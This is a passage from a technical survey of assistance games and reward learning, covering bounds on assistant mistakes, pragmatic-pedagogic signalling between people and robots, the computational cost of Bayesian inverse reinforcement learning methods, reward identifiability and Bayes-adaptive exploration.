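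The bound is most useful in long episodes. An assistant that makes ten mistakes in 200 steps loses 5 percent of the available reward, but in a ten-step episode it could be wrong at every step and still satisfy the bound.

The policy ignores how often a person with a given goal chooses each acceptable action. A full Bayesian update would use this information, but it would also lower the weight of the true goal whenever the person made an unusual choice, and the proof would no longer hold. The assistant therefore needs a human model that specifies only which actions are acceptable for each goal, which is less detail than usual.

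The assistant doesn't need accurate goal probabilities either. If it uses a distribution Q in place of the true distribution P, the bound rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, a standard measure of how badly Q approximates P. An assistant that treats all |G| goals as equally likely never makes more than log₂ |G| mistakes, whatever their true probabilities.

The guarantee no longer limits the number of mistakes if the true goal is missing from the assistant's list. The designer may have left it out, or the assistant may have crossed it off after the person slipped and did something that didn't suit their goal.

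No assistant can do much better in every case. Suppose the 1,024 goals are the leaves of a binary tree, and the person walks from the root to one of them. At each of the ten forks, both branches are equally likely, so any assistant guesses wrong half the time and makes five mistakes on average. Fern and colleagues left open whether the true worst case is closer to five or ten.

### Exact solutions in special cases

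The short-sighted policy is optimal if each goal makes only one action acceptable in each state. The person then does the same thing whatever the assistant suggests, so suggestions cannot affect what the assistant learns or where the person goes next. The assistant should therefore make the suggestion most likely to succeed. When several actions are acceptable, a suggestion can steer the person towards one of them, and looking ahead may do better than the short-sighted policy.

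If the world is also deterministic, an assistant can minimize its worst-case number of mistakes in polynomial time. The routes to all the goals form a tree, and this minimum equals the tree's rank. A leaf has rank 0. Any other node has the same rank as its highest-ranked child, or one more if two children tie for the highest. The assistant always suggests the highest-ranked branch, so if the person goes elsewhere, fewer mistakes can follow. A balanced binary tree with 1,024 leaves has rank 10. But if the goals branch off one by one from a single long path, the rank is 1, and the assistant makes at most one mistake.

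Suppose instead that each goal allows up to k acceptable actions in each state, where k is a constant. Minimizing the worst-case number of mistakes in a deterministic world is then NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, by the halving argument, the assistant can limit its mistakes to log₂ |G| on any path, and the person's behaviour branches only after a mistake, in up to k ways. A complete policy therefore has at most |G|^(1 + log₂ k) final outcomes, or about a million for 1,024 goals and k = 2. This bound is polynomial in |G|, so a computer can check a proposed policy efficiently, although finding the best one may be hard.

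### How little deeper search added

Fern and colleagues also tested assistants with twelve graduate students, who played two games. In the doorman game, they walked through a grid of 49 cells to fetch an object, opening a door at every step unless the assistant had already opened the right one. In the kitchen game, they prepared one of eight recipes. The kitchen game is not a helper-action MDP, because the person could not ignore what the assistant did.

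These assistants used ordinary Bayesian updates and variants of QMDP. In the doorman game, the better variant saved people 55 percent of their actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 percent.

In the kitchen, one assistant computed its values as if it would help perfectly from the next step onward. It tended to wait until it was nearly sure of the recipe, and it saved 54 percent of actions. Another assistant estimated its values by simulating the person finishing the task alone. It acted earlier and saved 64 percent. The difference is consistent with QMDP's tendency to overvalue waiting, since the second assistant's estimates did not assume perfect help later.

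The researchers then added a search through future beliefs and tested it on simulated people. The table shows the percentage of actions saved and the computing time per action for different search depths and numbers of sampled outcomes per action.

| Search | Doorman: actions saved | Doorman: time | Kitchen: actions saved | Kitchen: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 0.03 s | 63.8% | 0.01 s |
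| Depth 2, 1 sample | 58.8% | 0.10 s | 62.8% | 0.05 s |
| Depth 2, 2 samples | 59.7% | 0.35 s | 64.6% | 0.19 s |
| Depth 3, 1 sample | 60.0% | 0.38 s | 62.6% | 0.17 s |
| Depth 3, 2 samples | 62.3% | 2.61 s | 64.5% | 1.00 s |

The deepest search took about 80 times as long as no search in both games. It saved 8 percentage points more in the doorman game but made no significant difference in the kitchen game. The search also had an advantage in this test because it used the same model that generated the simulated people's behaviour. With a less accurate model, the search might have helped even less.

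However, these assistants could not ask questions. A person walking towards an object reveals the goal anyway, so an assistant has little reason to plan how to gather information. Fern and colleagues expected that an assistant that could ask questions would need a small amount of lookahead.

### Repeated games of one exchange

A mistake can also be tolerable because its effects end quickly. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a person and an assistant who play many short rounds. In each round, the person sees the current preference θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees this reward, unlike in the standard assistance game.

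The preference θ may change every round, so what the assistant learns about it in one round need not hold in the next. The assistant therefore has no reason to plan ahead with a belief about θ. It can usefully learn a convention instead, meaning which response should follow each human action.

Finding the best convention is still difficult because there are so many. With 20 preferences, 5 human actions and 10 assistant actions, the person has 5²⁰ possible policies and the assistant has 10⁵, which makes about 10¹⁹ pairs. The person's policy is easy to optimize once the assistant's is fixed, since the person can pick the best action for each preference. But the number of assistant policies grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

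The human actions are like buttons. The assistant's policy decides what each button does, and a person with preference θ presses the one that gives the best result. If a designer assigns the buttons one at a time, adding a button that makes soup is valuable unless another button already does. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and computer scientists have efficient methods for approximately maximizing them.

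The method first allows fractional choices, such as assigning a button 30 percent to soup and 70 percent to sandwich. This makes the problem convex, and a computer can solve it efficiently. It then picks a single function for each button at random, using the fractions as probabilities.

This last step can lose some of the value. Suppose k buttons together fully satisfy a preference in the fractional solution, each doing the right thing with weight 1/k. When each button's action is then chosen independently at random, the probability that none does the right thing is (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent. The person therefore keeps at least 1 − 1/e of the value, or about 63 percent.

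### Learning a convention separately

The two players must also arrive at the same convention without a central planner. In the proposed scheme, the person runs an algorithm that computes a good pair of policies from past preferences, then follows the human policy. The assistant does not know its own policy in the pair, so it learns by trial and error which response works best after each human action.

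The combined regret has two parts, one from the person and one from the assistant. The person's algorithm has regret of order √T over T rounds, and it changes its chosen pair of policies only about √T times. An assistant that must adapt to p changes has regret of order √(Tp), which is T^(3/4) when p = √T. The assistant's part is larger, so the combined regret is of order T^(3/4).

The players can do better if they agree on a code in advance. Whenever the person's algorithm changes its policies, the person plays a prearranged random sequence of actions to announce the change, then spells out the assistant's new policy. With 5 human actions, 10 assistant actions and a million rounds, the announcement takes 18 rounds and the policy another 8. The assistant doesn't have to relearn by trial and error, and the regret falls to order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000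 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, ignoring constants.

Regret here is the shortfall from (1 − 1/e) times the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. If that pair earns 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average reward approaches 0.57 per round. The pair may earn much less than a player who knows θ, because five buttons cannot always satisfy 20 different preferences.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some polynomial-time randomized algorithm never wrongly answers "yes" and finds a true "yes" with at least a fixed probability. The proof starts from the maximum coverage problem, in which one chooses k sets from a list to cover as many elements as possible. Each element becomes a preference, each set becomes an assistant action that satisfies the preferences in that set, and the person gets k buttons. Choosing what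 the buttons do is then the same as choosing the sets.

Feige had proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists of sets in which k sets cover everything from lists in which no k sets cover much more than 63 percent. If an efficient learner guaranteed a better fraction, one could run it on such a game for polynomially many rounds and use its policies to tell the two cases apart.

This hardness comes from having more preferences than signals, not from a long horizon, since it arises even in a single round. In these games, if the person had a separate button for every preference, with no penalty for pressing it, finding a perfect convention would be trivial.

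The guarantees also require that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that they can fail if preferences respond to the players' behaviour. With three preferences and two buttons, an adversary can always pick a preference that the players fail to communicate at least half of the time. In hindsight, some fixed convention that handles two of the three preferences would have succeeded in at least two thirds of the rounds. The players therefore average at least one sixth of a unit less per round than that convention, however long they play.

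A more practical limitation is that the human must also follow an algorithm. People do not run convex optimization in their heads or announce changes with random strings, so they would need software or instructions. The assistant's side is more flexible, because any learner that adapts well enough to changes can achieve the slower rate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case in which one preference lasts through a long interaction, as it usually does in an assistance game.

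### When one action can reveal the goal

In longer interactions with a fixed goal, a person can help the assistant by choosing actions that communicate the goal. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) called such a person pedagogic, and called a robot pragmatic if it interprets the person's actions as deliberate signals. They tested this pairing in a simulated kitchen with four recipes, where the person chose actions noisily, with a rationality parameter β of 5. A pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot prepared the right meal 97 percent of the time. When the person acted as though the robot already knew the recipe, and the robot interpreted the actions that way, they succeeded only 46 percent of the time.

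Fisac and colleagues pointed out that computing such a solution still takes as much work as solving a POMDP in general. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified games in which it is easy. They build up the solution in four levels of reasoning:

- H0 is a person who works towards the goal as if alone.
- R1 is a robot that assumes the person is H0 and updates its belief accordingly.
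- H2 is a person who anticipates how R1 will interpret and respond to each action.
- R3 is a robot that assumes the person is H2.

R3 is the robot that actually acts, and the other three are models that it uses to interpret the person.

### The limit on inference

Lazarski and Fisac illustrate these levels with a person and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds the third block and the robot adds the fourth. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1.

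A person who wants the low shape must place their block at the side. If they want the tall shape, they can start with either block, and H0 chooses between the two at random. So when R1 sees a block at the side, it is only twice as likely under the low shape as under the tall one. If R1 initially gives the low shape probability b, its new belief is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

R1 adds its block at the side only if this probability is more than 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. Suppose b is 1/4. If the person starts with a block at the side, R1's belief in the low shape rises only to 0.4, so R1 still puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts with a block on top, R1 becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it. The person therefore has no way to get the low shape. Making the person more rational doesn't help, because the formula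 already assumes a perfectly rational H0.

H2 breaks this deadlock. Suppose R1 chooses actions a little randomly but favors better ones, following the Boltzmann model with β = 1. With b = 1/4, a person who wants the low shape can expect 0.80 from starting at the side and −0.24 from starting on top. For the tall shape, the values are 1.20 and 1.76. H2 therefore starts at the side for the low shape and on top for the tall one. R3 knows this, so it can now infer from a block at the side that the person wants the low shape.

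### When the method is exact

Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable if it meets two conditions. First, none of H2's best actions for one goal can also be a best action for another goal. Second, after H2 takes any of these actions, the two players must still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start, so signalling the goal does not reduce their reward.

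This strategy is optimal because the person's action reveals the goal, the robot then responds with full knowledge, and the team earns the most it could have earned even without uncertainty. QMDP's assumption that uncertainty disappears after one step is true here, though it is usually too optimistic.

An algorithm can check both conditions as it computes the solution, and if either fails, it reports the failure instead of returning a bad policy. Given the values for each known goal, its running time is proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|, the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions. With 20 of each, the product is 8,000.

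The first condition can easily fail. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) notes that pragmatic-pedagogic reasoning does not guarantee a different signal for every hypothesis. A person can't signal each goal differently if there are more goals than actions, as when they have two buttons and want one of four meals. The second condition excludes the earlier example in which a person gave up 0.02 of value to show a robot how many paperclips they wanted.

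The person must also notice small differences in value. Suppose the robot initially gives the low shape a probability of only 1 percent, and R1 is as random as before. For a person who wants the tall shape, starting on top is then worth only 0.017 more than starting at the side, because R1 will probably complete the tall shape either way. The person's β would have to be about 270 for a block at the side to raise R3's belief in the low shape above 1/2. With b = 1/4, a β of 5 is enough to raise that belief to 86 percent. If R1 made no errors, both starting moves would have the same value whichever shape the person wanted, and H2 would have no reason to signal.

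### People who don't signal

A robot that expects signals can misread a person who isn't sending any. With b = 1/4 and otherwise perfect play, the probabilities of completing the right shape are as follows.

| | Robot R1 (assumes the person acts alone) | Robot R3 (expects signals) |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts alone (H0) | 75% | 62.5% |
| Person signals (H2) | 75% | 100% |

R1 always completes the tall shape, so it is right three quarters of the time. When R3 works with a person who acts alone, it always gets the low shape right but gets the tall shape wrong whenever the person starts at the side. R3 does better than R1 overall if more than a third of people follow the convention.

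Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that this ordering holds in any game where both players share a reward. Interpreting a person who acts alone as a teacher never gives a better result than interpreting a teacher as a person who acts alone. The proof requires only that the robot responds optimally to the person it expects, and that a teacher does at least as well with a robot like R1 as a person acting alone would.

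Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on recorded behaviour from 60 people, who moved through a grid where some tile colours were safe and others lost them points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their moves. Even from these participants, the robot that expected teaching was no better at inferring which tiles were safe, and was slightly but not significantly worse. They found evidence that people differ in how much they teach, and this variation hurts a robot that relies on teaching more than it hurts one that doesn't. Estimating how much each person was teaching made no difference.

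The participants never saw a robot respond, however, so they could not learn how their moves would affect what it did. Lazarski and Fisac argue that pragmatic robots give people more control whether or not the human model is accurate. In the block example, a person who learns R3's convention can get either shape, but no amount of practice with R1 will produce the low one.

### What each class assumes

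| | Helper-action MDPs | Repeated one-step games | Action-separable games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong response | None beyond the missed bonus | A lower reward in that round only | Can spoil the whole task |
| Horizon | Any, though the bound matters most in long episodes | One exchange per round, with a preference that may change | Any, but the first human action settles the goal |
| The person | Accepts suitable help and never acts against the goal | Follows a learning algorithm | Anticipates the robot's inferences and is perfectly rational |
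| Guarantee | Expected mistakes at most the entropy of the goals | Approaches at least 63% of the best fixed pair of policies | Optimal |

Even the small kitchen from the beginning can fall outside all three classes. The robot can do harm by adding a wrong ingredient, which spoils the meal. The person wants the same meal for several rounds, and each round affects the next. With two recipes, the person's first action may show which one they want. But the person has only four actions, so with five recipes at least two must share the same first action, and the robot again has to plan with a belief about which recipe the person wants.

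## The cost of computing a belief over objectives

In the small kitchen, updating the belief takes almost no computation, because the designer has already written down how likely each action is for each meal. Most designers don't have these probabilities, so they usually assume that the person acts alone and follows the Boltzmann model, in which P(h | x, θ) is proportional to exp(β Q(x, h; θ)).

To compute the values Q(x, h; θ), the agent has to solve an MDP with θ as the objective, so it has to plan before it can learn anything from what the person does. One solution gives the value of every action in every state, so further observations take little extra work, but each candidate θ needs its own solution.

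### One step of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers call the inference of a reward function from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. In the Bayesian version that Ramachandran and Amir introduced, each state has its own unknown reward, so Θ is a continuous space with one dimension per state and the agent cannot list the candidates. It draws samples instead, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of Θ in proportion to its probability. One step works like this:

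1. Change the current candidate θ slightly to get a neighbour θ′.
2. Solve the MDP for θ′.
3. Use the resulting values to compute the probability of all the observed actions under θ′, and multiply it by the prior probability of θ′.
4. Divide by the same product for θ. If the ratio is at least 1, move to θ′. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, or stay and count θ again.

Suppose the prior is uniform, β is 1, and the person has made a single choice between two actions. Under θ, the chosen action is worth 1 more than the other, so the choice has a probability of 73 percent. Under θ′, it is worth only 0.5 more, so the probability is 62 percent. The sampler moves from θ to θ′ with probability 0.62/0.73, or about 85 percent. It doesn't have to compute the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the same for both candidates and cancels.

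A run of 10,000 steps therefore takes 10,000 MDP solutions, plus one for the starting point, because rejected candidates need solving too. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces the work by checking whether the old optimal policy is still optimal for θ′, which only requires evaluating that policy. If it isn't, the algorithm starts from the old policy and usually needs only a few rounds of improvement. So 10,000 is an upper limit on the number of full solutions after the first.

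However, 10,000 steps give far fewer than 10,000 independent samples, because each candidate resembles the one before. Ramachandran and Amir proved that with N states and a uniform prior, the walk comes within ε of the right distribution in about N² log(1/ε) steps, provided that no reward is larger than a constant divided by N. Dividing every reward by N to meet this condition changes the human model, although they consider the restriction harmless because the best policy stays the same. With the same β, the person becomes almost indifferent between actions, so the demonstrations provide little evidence about θ. Multiplying β by N restores the original model, but the bound on the number of steps then grows exponentially with N.

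### Starting from the values

Going from rewards to values requires planning, but going from values to rewards takes one pass through the Bellman equation:

r(x, h) = Q(x, h) − γ Σ T(x, h, x′) max over h′ of Q(x′, h′).

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler based on this fact. ValueWalk proposes a set of values, computes the rewards that would produce them, and then uses the values to compute the likelihood and the rewards to compute the prior. The calculation is also differentiable, so the sampler can follow the slope of the probability and take larger steps. The table shows the time each method needed on small grids to produce the equivalent of one independent sample.

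| States | PolicyWalk | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 seconds | 0.20 seconds |
| 36 | 9.00 seconds | 0.71 seconds |
| 144 | 246.43 seconds | 0.77 seconds |

At these rates, 10,000 independent samples for the largest grid would take PolicyWalk about four weeks and ValueWalk about two hours.

Variational methods are faster still. They approximate the true belief with a distribution from a simple family, often Gaussian, and adjust its parameters to make the fit as close as possible. On three simulated control tasks, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, while AVRIL, a variational method by Chan and van der Schaar, took one to five minutes. But AVRIL keeps only a point estimate of the values and ties its rewards to that estimate, which makes its belief about the rewards much too narrow.

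*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) fits a distribution to the values themselves. The paper tests this method, QVIRL, on 100 random grids with 64 states, where ValueWalk could supply a nearly exact belief for comparison. Intervals meant to contain the true reward 90 percent of the time did so 89 percent of the time with ValueWalk, 90 percent with QVIRL and 52 percent with AVRIL, even though AVRIL's main setting had been tuned in its favour. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, policies planned for the mean reward scored 75 with ValueWalk, 71 with QVIRL and −22 with AVRIL.

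QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels and scored close to a strong method that learns only a point estimate. Nobody can compute the exact belief for a problem of that size, so the evidence that QVIRL's uncertainty is accurate comes from the small grids.

### Inferring what a designer meant

A reward function that somebody has written down is also evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as a proxy w that the designer chose because it led to good behaviour in the training environment. Let φ(w) describe the behaviour that results from optimizing w there, for example how much time the robot spends on grass and how soon it reaches its target. The true reward θ assigns a weight to each of these features. The probability that the designer writes w is then

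P(w | θ) = exp(β θ·φ(w)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(β θ·φ(w′)) over every proxy w′ the designer could have written.

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1 covers only a few actions, and solving the MDP once gives every term. Here the sum, Z(θ), covers every possible reward function, and each term requires solving a separate planning problem. Z(θ) also differs between candidates, so it does not cancel when the sampler compares two of them. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. The agent cannot leave Z(θ) out, because a candidate that gave every behaviour a high reward would then look well supported whatever the designer wrote.

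With 10,000 candidates and 1,000 possible proxies, computing every term from scratch would take 10 million plans. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) stores the simulated behaviour for each proxy w and reuses it for every candidate θ, which is possible because φ(w) does not depend on θ. This leaves 1,000 plans and 10 million short multiplications. The method only works while the list of proxies is short, and ten features with ten possible weights each already give 10 billion proxies.

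Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first replaces the full sum with a sum over a random sample of proxies plus the candidate itself, so each candidate still requires a plan. The second sums over possible trajectories instead of proxies. The robot then reasons as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and the problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The normalizing term is also hard to compute when a person can choose from a continuous range of movements. According to *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023), earlier work in robotics ignored this term, estimated it from samples or replaced it with the reward of the best trajectory.

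### Comparing whole trajectories

An agent can avoid the inner planning problem by asking for a different kind of evidence. Suppose a person watches two recorded trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, and says which is better. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model,

P(person prefers τ₂ | θ) = exp(β r(τ₂; θ)) / (exp(β r(τ₁; θ)) + exp(β r(τ₂; θ))),

where r(τ; θ) is the total reward along the recording. To evaluate this, the agent only has to add up the rewards in two recordings. A demonstrated action is informative only in comparison with everything else the person could have done, which is why the agent has to plan. Here the person has just two options, and the agent has both of them on file.

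*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses this likelihood in a method called Bayesian REX. The method first trains a neural network to summarize each Atari screen in 64 features, then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those features. Since the features never change, the agent can add them up once for each recording. With 12 recordings, testing a new set of weights then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and little other computation.

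The sampler produced 100,000 candidates in about five minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to train the feature network. Brown and colleagues estimated that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor to produce one, so 10,000 would take over eleven years. The agent no longer plans for every candidate, but it still has to plan once at the end to find a good policy for the inferred reward.

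Bayesian REX is faster than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but not always more accurate. On small grids where both were feasible, Bayesian REX did much better when the demonstrations were flawed but ranked, while the standard method did significantly better when the agent had more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings.

Developers of language models train reward models on the same kind of comparison, but *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that the standard ones give a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) amortizes the calculation by training a network to output a distribution directly. For two answers, the network gives a probability that people prefer the first and a confidence score. At a probability of 80 percent, a score of 10 corresponds to a standard deviation of 12 percentage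 points, and a score of 100 to 4 points. This takes very little computation per comparison, but it describes each comparison separately, and a planner needs a belief over whole reward functions to work out how several uncertain rewards vary together.

### Overconfidence

More computation can correct overconfidence that comes from the approximation. For example, AVRIL's intervals were too narrow, and a slower sampler produced accurate ones from the same data. Correcting this overconfidence also helps an agent choose what to ask. When Bajgar and colleagues used each method to choose which demonstrations to request, AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests, while QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk.

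But an exact calculation can also be overconfident if the human model is wrong. The Atari experiment used all 66 possible comparisons between pairs of its 12 recordings. If a person had produced them by ranking the recordings once, one misjudged recording could have affected up to 11 comparisons, yet the likelihood would have treated these as independent mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that uncertainty estimates have to account for dependence between comparisons and for errors in the model. A wrong β has a similar effect. In tests with QVIRL, slightly underestimating the person's rationality did less harm than slightly overestimating it.

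### Missing candidates

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the candidates it starts with. Suppose the robot considers only soup and a sandwich, and expects tomatoes first half of the time from someone who wants soup and one time in ten from someone who wants a sandwich. Its new owner always wants stew, and adds tomatoes first in 40 of 100 meals. If the robot assumes that the owner wants the same thing every time, it ends up giving soup odds of about four trillion to one over a sandwich. The robot has calculated these odds correctly, but more data only make it more confident in a wrong answer because stew is not among its candidates.

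A faster computer solves the problem if the designer left stew out because a longer list would have taken too long to process, but not if the designer never thought of stew. It also doesn't help when Bayesian REX's frozen features leave something out, since no set of weights can then express a preference about it.

A belief with suitable candidates can still be misleading if the agent hasn't been shown the right examples. In the Atari game Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues tested a policy that did nothing and survived until the emulator timed out. Its average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best trained policy, although its real score was 0. An agent that looked only at the average would have missed the warning in the worst 5 percent of sampled reward functions, where the idle policy earned −1,557 or less. In Breakout, where an idle policy also looked good, the researchers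 added one idle recording, ranked below the original demonstrations, and one skilful recording, ranked above them. The idle policy's predicted reward then fell from 41.2 to −5.0, a correction that drawing more samples from the old belief could not have produced.

### Rewards that no data can tell apart

Some candidate objectives can't be told apart, however much evidence of a given kind the agent collects. In a small grid that Bajgar and colleagues studied, a person always walked to the exit. The exit could have had a positive reward, or a mildly negative one that the person accepted to escape something worse, and both explanations fit the behaviour.

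Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions cannot be distinguished using several kinds of data. One way to produce such reward functions is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(x) to each state and adds γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward for moving from x to x′. Along a trajectory, each state's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the starting state's number remains. The total reward therefore changes by the same amount for every policy, and a Boltzmann-rational person behaves exactly as before.

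Demonstrations also cannot reveal how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose a delivery route ends at one of two docks with equal probability. A reward of 1 at each dock gives the same average as a reward of 10 at one and −8 at the other, so both lead to the same behaviour.

Neither kind of tie matters if the agent only needs the best policy for the environment in which it learned, because it can pick any of the tied candidates. But if the first dock closes and every delivery goes to the second, the route is worth 1 under one candidate and −8 under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the transition probabilities change, you can choose any average reward for the affected actions and find a reward function that produces it and still fits all the old data. The proof requires that rewards can depend on the next state.

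Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations, and mistakes help because their frequency shows how much more a person values one option than another. With β = 1, a person who chooses one recording 73 percent of the time values it 1 unit more than the other, and a person who chooses it 88 percent of the time values it 2 units more. Someone who never made a mistake would reveal only which recording they valued more. If people compare short fragments as well as whole trajectories, unlimited noisy comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. This requires mistakes to follow the Boltzmann model exactly, which real mistakes are unlikely to do.

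More computation cannot distinguish between objectives that fit the evidence equally well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose designer tested it only on grass and dirt, and that later encounters lava. Every possible weight on lava produces the same behaviour in training, so if the prior on lava's weight is independent of the weights on other terrain, an exact calculation leaves it unchanged. If that prior averages to zero, a robot that plans with the mean reward will drive over lava as readily as over neutral ground. The robot in the paper avoids lava because it plans for the bad cases in its belief. To learn lava's weight, it would need evidence from an environment that contains lava. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that observing people in several environments can resolve ambiguities that remain in any one of them.

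## Bayesian reinforcement learning

An agent can often influence what evidence it gets about its objective, for instance by trying something new and seeing how a person reacts. Bayesian reinforcement learning treats this as a planning problem. The agent starts with a belief about an unknown MDP and plans knowing that each action will change both its belief and the state of the world.

The standard model is the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its states are pairs (x, b) of a world state and a belief, which researchers call hyperstates. The parameter θ can stand for unknown transition probabilities as well as unknown rewards. The agent normally sees each reward as it earns it, so an observation z consists of the next state and the reward. The Bellman equation is the one given earlier for planning with a belief:

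V(x, b) = max over a of { Σ b(θ) r(x, a; θ) + γ Σ P(z | x, b, a) V(x′, b′) },

where P(z | x, b, a) is the average of P(z | x, a; θ) over the belief. A policy that solves it is Bayes-optimal, which means that no other policy earns more on average under the agent's initial belief. Such a policy gives up reward to learn only when it expects to earn more than that back.

### Counting the beliefs

Suppose a robot serves a person one of K breakfasts each morning and receives a reward of 1 if the person likes it and 0 otherwise. Each breakfast has an unknown probability of pleasing the person, and these K probabilities make up θ. This is a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one world state and several actions, called arms, whose rewards are unknown.

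If the robot initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, its belief depends only on how often the person has liked and disliked each breakfast. After s likes and f dislikes of a breakfast, the chance that the person will like it next time is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). After n mornings, the robot could hold any of (n + 2K − 1)! / (n! (2K − 1)!) beliefs, one for each way to divide n among the 2K counts of likes and dislikes.

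| Mornings | 1 breakfast | 3 breakfasts | 10 breakfasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 3,003 | about 20 million |
| 100 | 101 | about 97 million | about 4.9 × 10²¹ |

Histories that lead to the same belief are counted only once in these numbers. With three breakfasts, there are about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ different histories of 100 mornings. A problem with more than one world state can be far larger, because the agent may need separate counts for every pair of state and action.

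### Independent arms

Bandits with independent arms are an exception. Gittins and Jones showed in 1974 that an agent with an infinite horizon and ordinary discounting can solve the problem one arm at a time. The agent computes a number for each arm, now called the Gittins index, and always chooses the arm with the highest index. The index is

max over τ of E[ Σ γⁱ rᵢ ] / E[ Σ γⁱ ], with both sums over the steps i before τ,

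where τ is a rule for when to stop, which may depend on the rewards so far. It is the best average reward per unit of discounted time that the agent could get from that arm alone.

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, count the evaluations needed for a trial with three treatments, which has the same structure as the breakfast problem. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cutoff at 100 patients, working backwards through the joint beliefs takes about 1.12 billion evaluations. The Gittins method takes 4,851, and its table of indices works for any number of treatments. Computing the indices for an arm with S possible states takes on the order of S³ operations, so the total grows only linearly with the number of arms, as *Reinforcement Learning for Markovian Bandits* (2021) notes. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for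 Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) argues that people avoid the indices mainly because they wrongly believe they are hard to compute.

The index includes the value of learning. Suppose the person has liked porridge five times and disliked it twice, so the robot estimates a 67 percent chance that they will like it next time. It estimates a 50 percent chance for pancakes, which it has never served. With a discount factor of 0.99, Villar and colleagues' table gives porridge an index of 0.818 and pancakes an index of 0.870, so the robot should serve pancakes.

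The method requires that choosing one arm leaves the belief about every other arm unchanged. If people who like pancakes usually like waffles too, serving pancakes also changes the belief about waffles, and the theorem no longer applies. An unknown objective usually creates such links, because one θ determines the rewards of many actions. *The Gittins Index* (2025) reports that the index still gives strong policies in various harder problems, although the general proof of optimality does not cover them.

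### Planning with an average model

The approximation that needs the least computation is the mean MDP, described earlier, which here averages transition probabilities as well as rewards. Each round of planning takes about as much computation as planning for a known objective. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the method keeps the dynamics of the world but avoids the rapid growth in the number of beliefs to plan over.

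An agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected immediate reward can also get stuck. Suppose a robot knows that a person likes porridge on 60 percent of mornings. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the person likes pancakes on 90 percent of mornings, and a 70 percent chance that they like them on only 30 percent. The robot therefore puts the chance that the person will like pancakes on a given morning at 48 percent, so it serves porridge, learns nothing about pancakes and serves porridge forever. Yet if at least eight mornings remain, the person would on average like more of the breakfasts if the robot served pancakes once and then continued with whichever breakfast looked better.

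One remedy is to add an exploration bonus to the reward of unfamiliar actions. In the Bayesian Exploration Bonus algorithm, or BEB, Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, use a bonus of β/(1 + n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, including any counts that the prior contributes. The agent still solves only one MDP at a time. With β = 2H² for a horizon of H steps, Kolter and Ng proved that the agent is within ε of Bayes-optimal on all but about

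|X| |A| H⁶ / ε²

steps, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With five states, two actions, a horizon of ten and ε = 1, that is 10 million steps. The proof also requires a particular kind of prior, in which the transitions from different state–action pairs are independent.

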